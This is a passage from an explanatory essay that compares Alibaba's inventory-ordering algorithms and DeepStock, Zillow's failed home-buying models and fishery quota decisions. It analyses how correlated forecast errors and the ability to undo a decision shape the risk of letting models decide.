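An algorithm that had learned how delivery times depend on order size could avoid this. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference between algorithms and buyers. The algorithms worked best for products that rarely sell, such as toilet brushes, while buyers concentrated on fast sellers such as toilet paper. If customers rushed to buy the products that people managed, that too would have increased both orders and shortages. Alibaba also employed three of the four researchers.

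By the end of the trial, algorithms ordered more than half of Tmall Mart's products. The number of products each buyer looked after, previously as many as several thousand, fell by 70 percent. People still handled products with frequent promotions or price changes, which require coordination with other departments. They also talked to suppliers, who sometimes share private information.

### DeepStock

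Alibaba later developed a system called DeepStock with outside researchers, including some from the earlier study. Columbia Business School, where one of them teaches, reports that by late 2025 it managed more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. DeepStock does not let its neural network order any amount it likes. In one version, the network chooses a target stock level, and the system orders only what is needed to reach it:

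order = target − stock − goods on order

The usual rule for inventory problems is to order enough to bring stock up to a target. A network built around this rule still has to learn the right target from sales, promotions and delivery times, but it doesn't have to learn that a full warehouse needs fewer new goods. Without the rule built in, the developers' programs often needed long adjustment before they worked well, and some placed large orders when there was already plenty in stock.

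In live use, DeepStock shortened the time products spent in warehouses without causing more shortages. The estimated savings were $50 million in inventory and $1.8 million a year in the cost of capital, or about $50 and $1.80 for each product in each warehouse. A saving this small would not pay for much of a buyer's time, but a computer can make the decision at very little cost. The results show that a simple rule from inventory theory can make a learning program more reliable, but they include no comparison with human buyers, so they do not show whether DeepStock orders better than people do.

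### Zillow's home-buying business

The US property website Zillow also used models to guide very large purchases, with a much worse result. In 2018, it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. To make a suitable offer, the company had to predict what the home would sell for months later.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In October it stopped signing new contracts and at first blamed a backlog in renovations (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021). Two weeks later, it closed its home-buying business and announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff.

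In one quarter, Zillow (2021) reduced the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It planned to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each, so it had overestimated prices by very roughly 8 percent. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

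According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed house prices that had proved too hard to forecast six months or more ahead. Unpredictability alone would not explain a loss of this size if the forecast errors had been unrelated. If each forecast typically misses by 5 percent, unrelated errors across 9,680 homes would nearly cancel, and the average error would typically be 0.05 percent, or about $2 million in total. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5 because all the homes depend on the same market, the average error is typically 3.5 percent, or about $137 million in total, and buying more homes barely reduces that percentage.

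A company that bases its offers on a model can also overpay when the model is right on average, because owners who know what their homes are worth will reject low offers. If the company offers $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000 for three homes worth $400,000 each, only the second and third owners will accept, and it will overpay by an average of $10,000. The backlog made matters worse, because each delay meant the company had to forecast prices further ahead and would hold more homes if the market turned.

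Zillow's announcement does not describe how much its pricing staff changed the models' offers, so it does not show whether their changes reduced or increased the losses. Executives, not a model, decided how fast to expand. The failure also does not show that experienced buyers would have forecast prices better, though they could have bought far fewer homes while the forecasts were unproven.

### How soon an error shows and whether anyone can undo it

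Cod scientists relied on optimistic estimates of the current stock, and Zillow on optimistic estimates of future prices, neither of which could yet be observed. A better calculation of the quota or the offer from these estimates would not have helped much. The same error affected many decisions, so it grew instead of averaging out. The data could also mislead, because crews fished where cod were plentiful and homeowners accepted the offers that were too high. Alibaba's human buyers made a similar mistake during the lockdowns, when they all responded to the same shortage in the same way.

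The cases differ more in what happens after a mistake.

| Decision | When an error usually shows | What a correction can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Cod quota | After several years of new data | Less fishing helps, but recovery can take decades |
| Duck season | At the next spring survey, if weather does not hide it | A shorter season the next year |
| Store order | Within days or weeks | The store can reorder or sell the surplus |
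| Home purchase | At resale, months later | The company can stop buying but must absorb the loss |

A retailer that orders every three days makes 15 decisions about a product in six weeks. Canada made about as many decisions on northern cod between 1977 and the closure in 1992, and the stock estimates were too high for much of that time. It is therefore risky to assume that Alibaba's success would carry over to a fishery, even with an equally good algorithm. An online store can let a program make small mistakes and learn from them, but a fishery needs protection that works even when the estimate is wrong. Closing large areas to fishing, for example, limits the share of the stock that a fleet can reach, regardless of the model's estimate.
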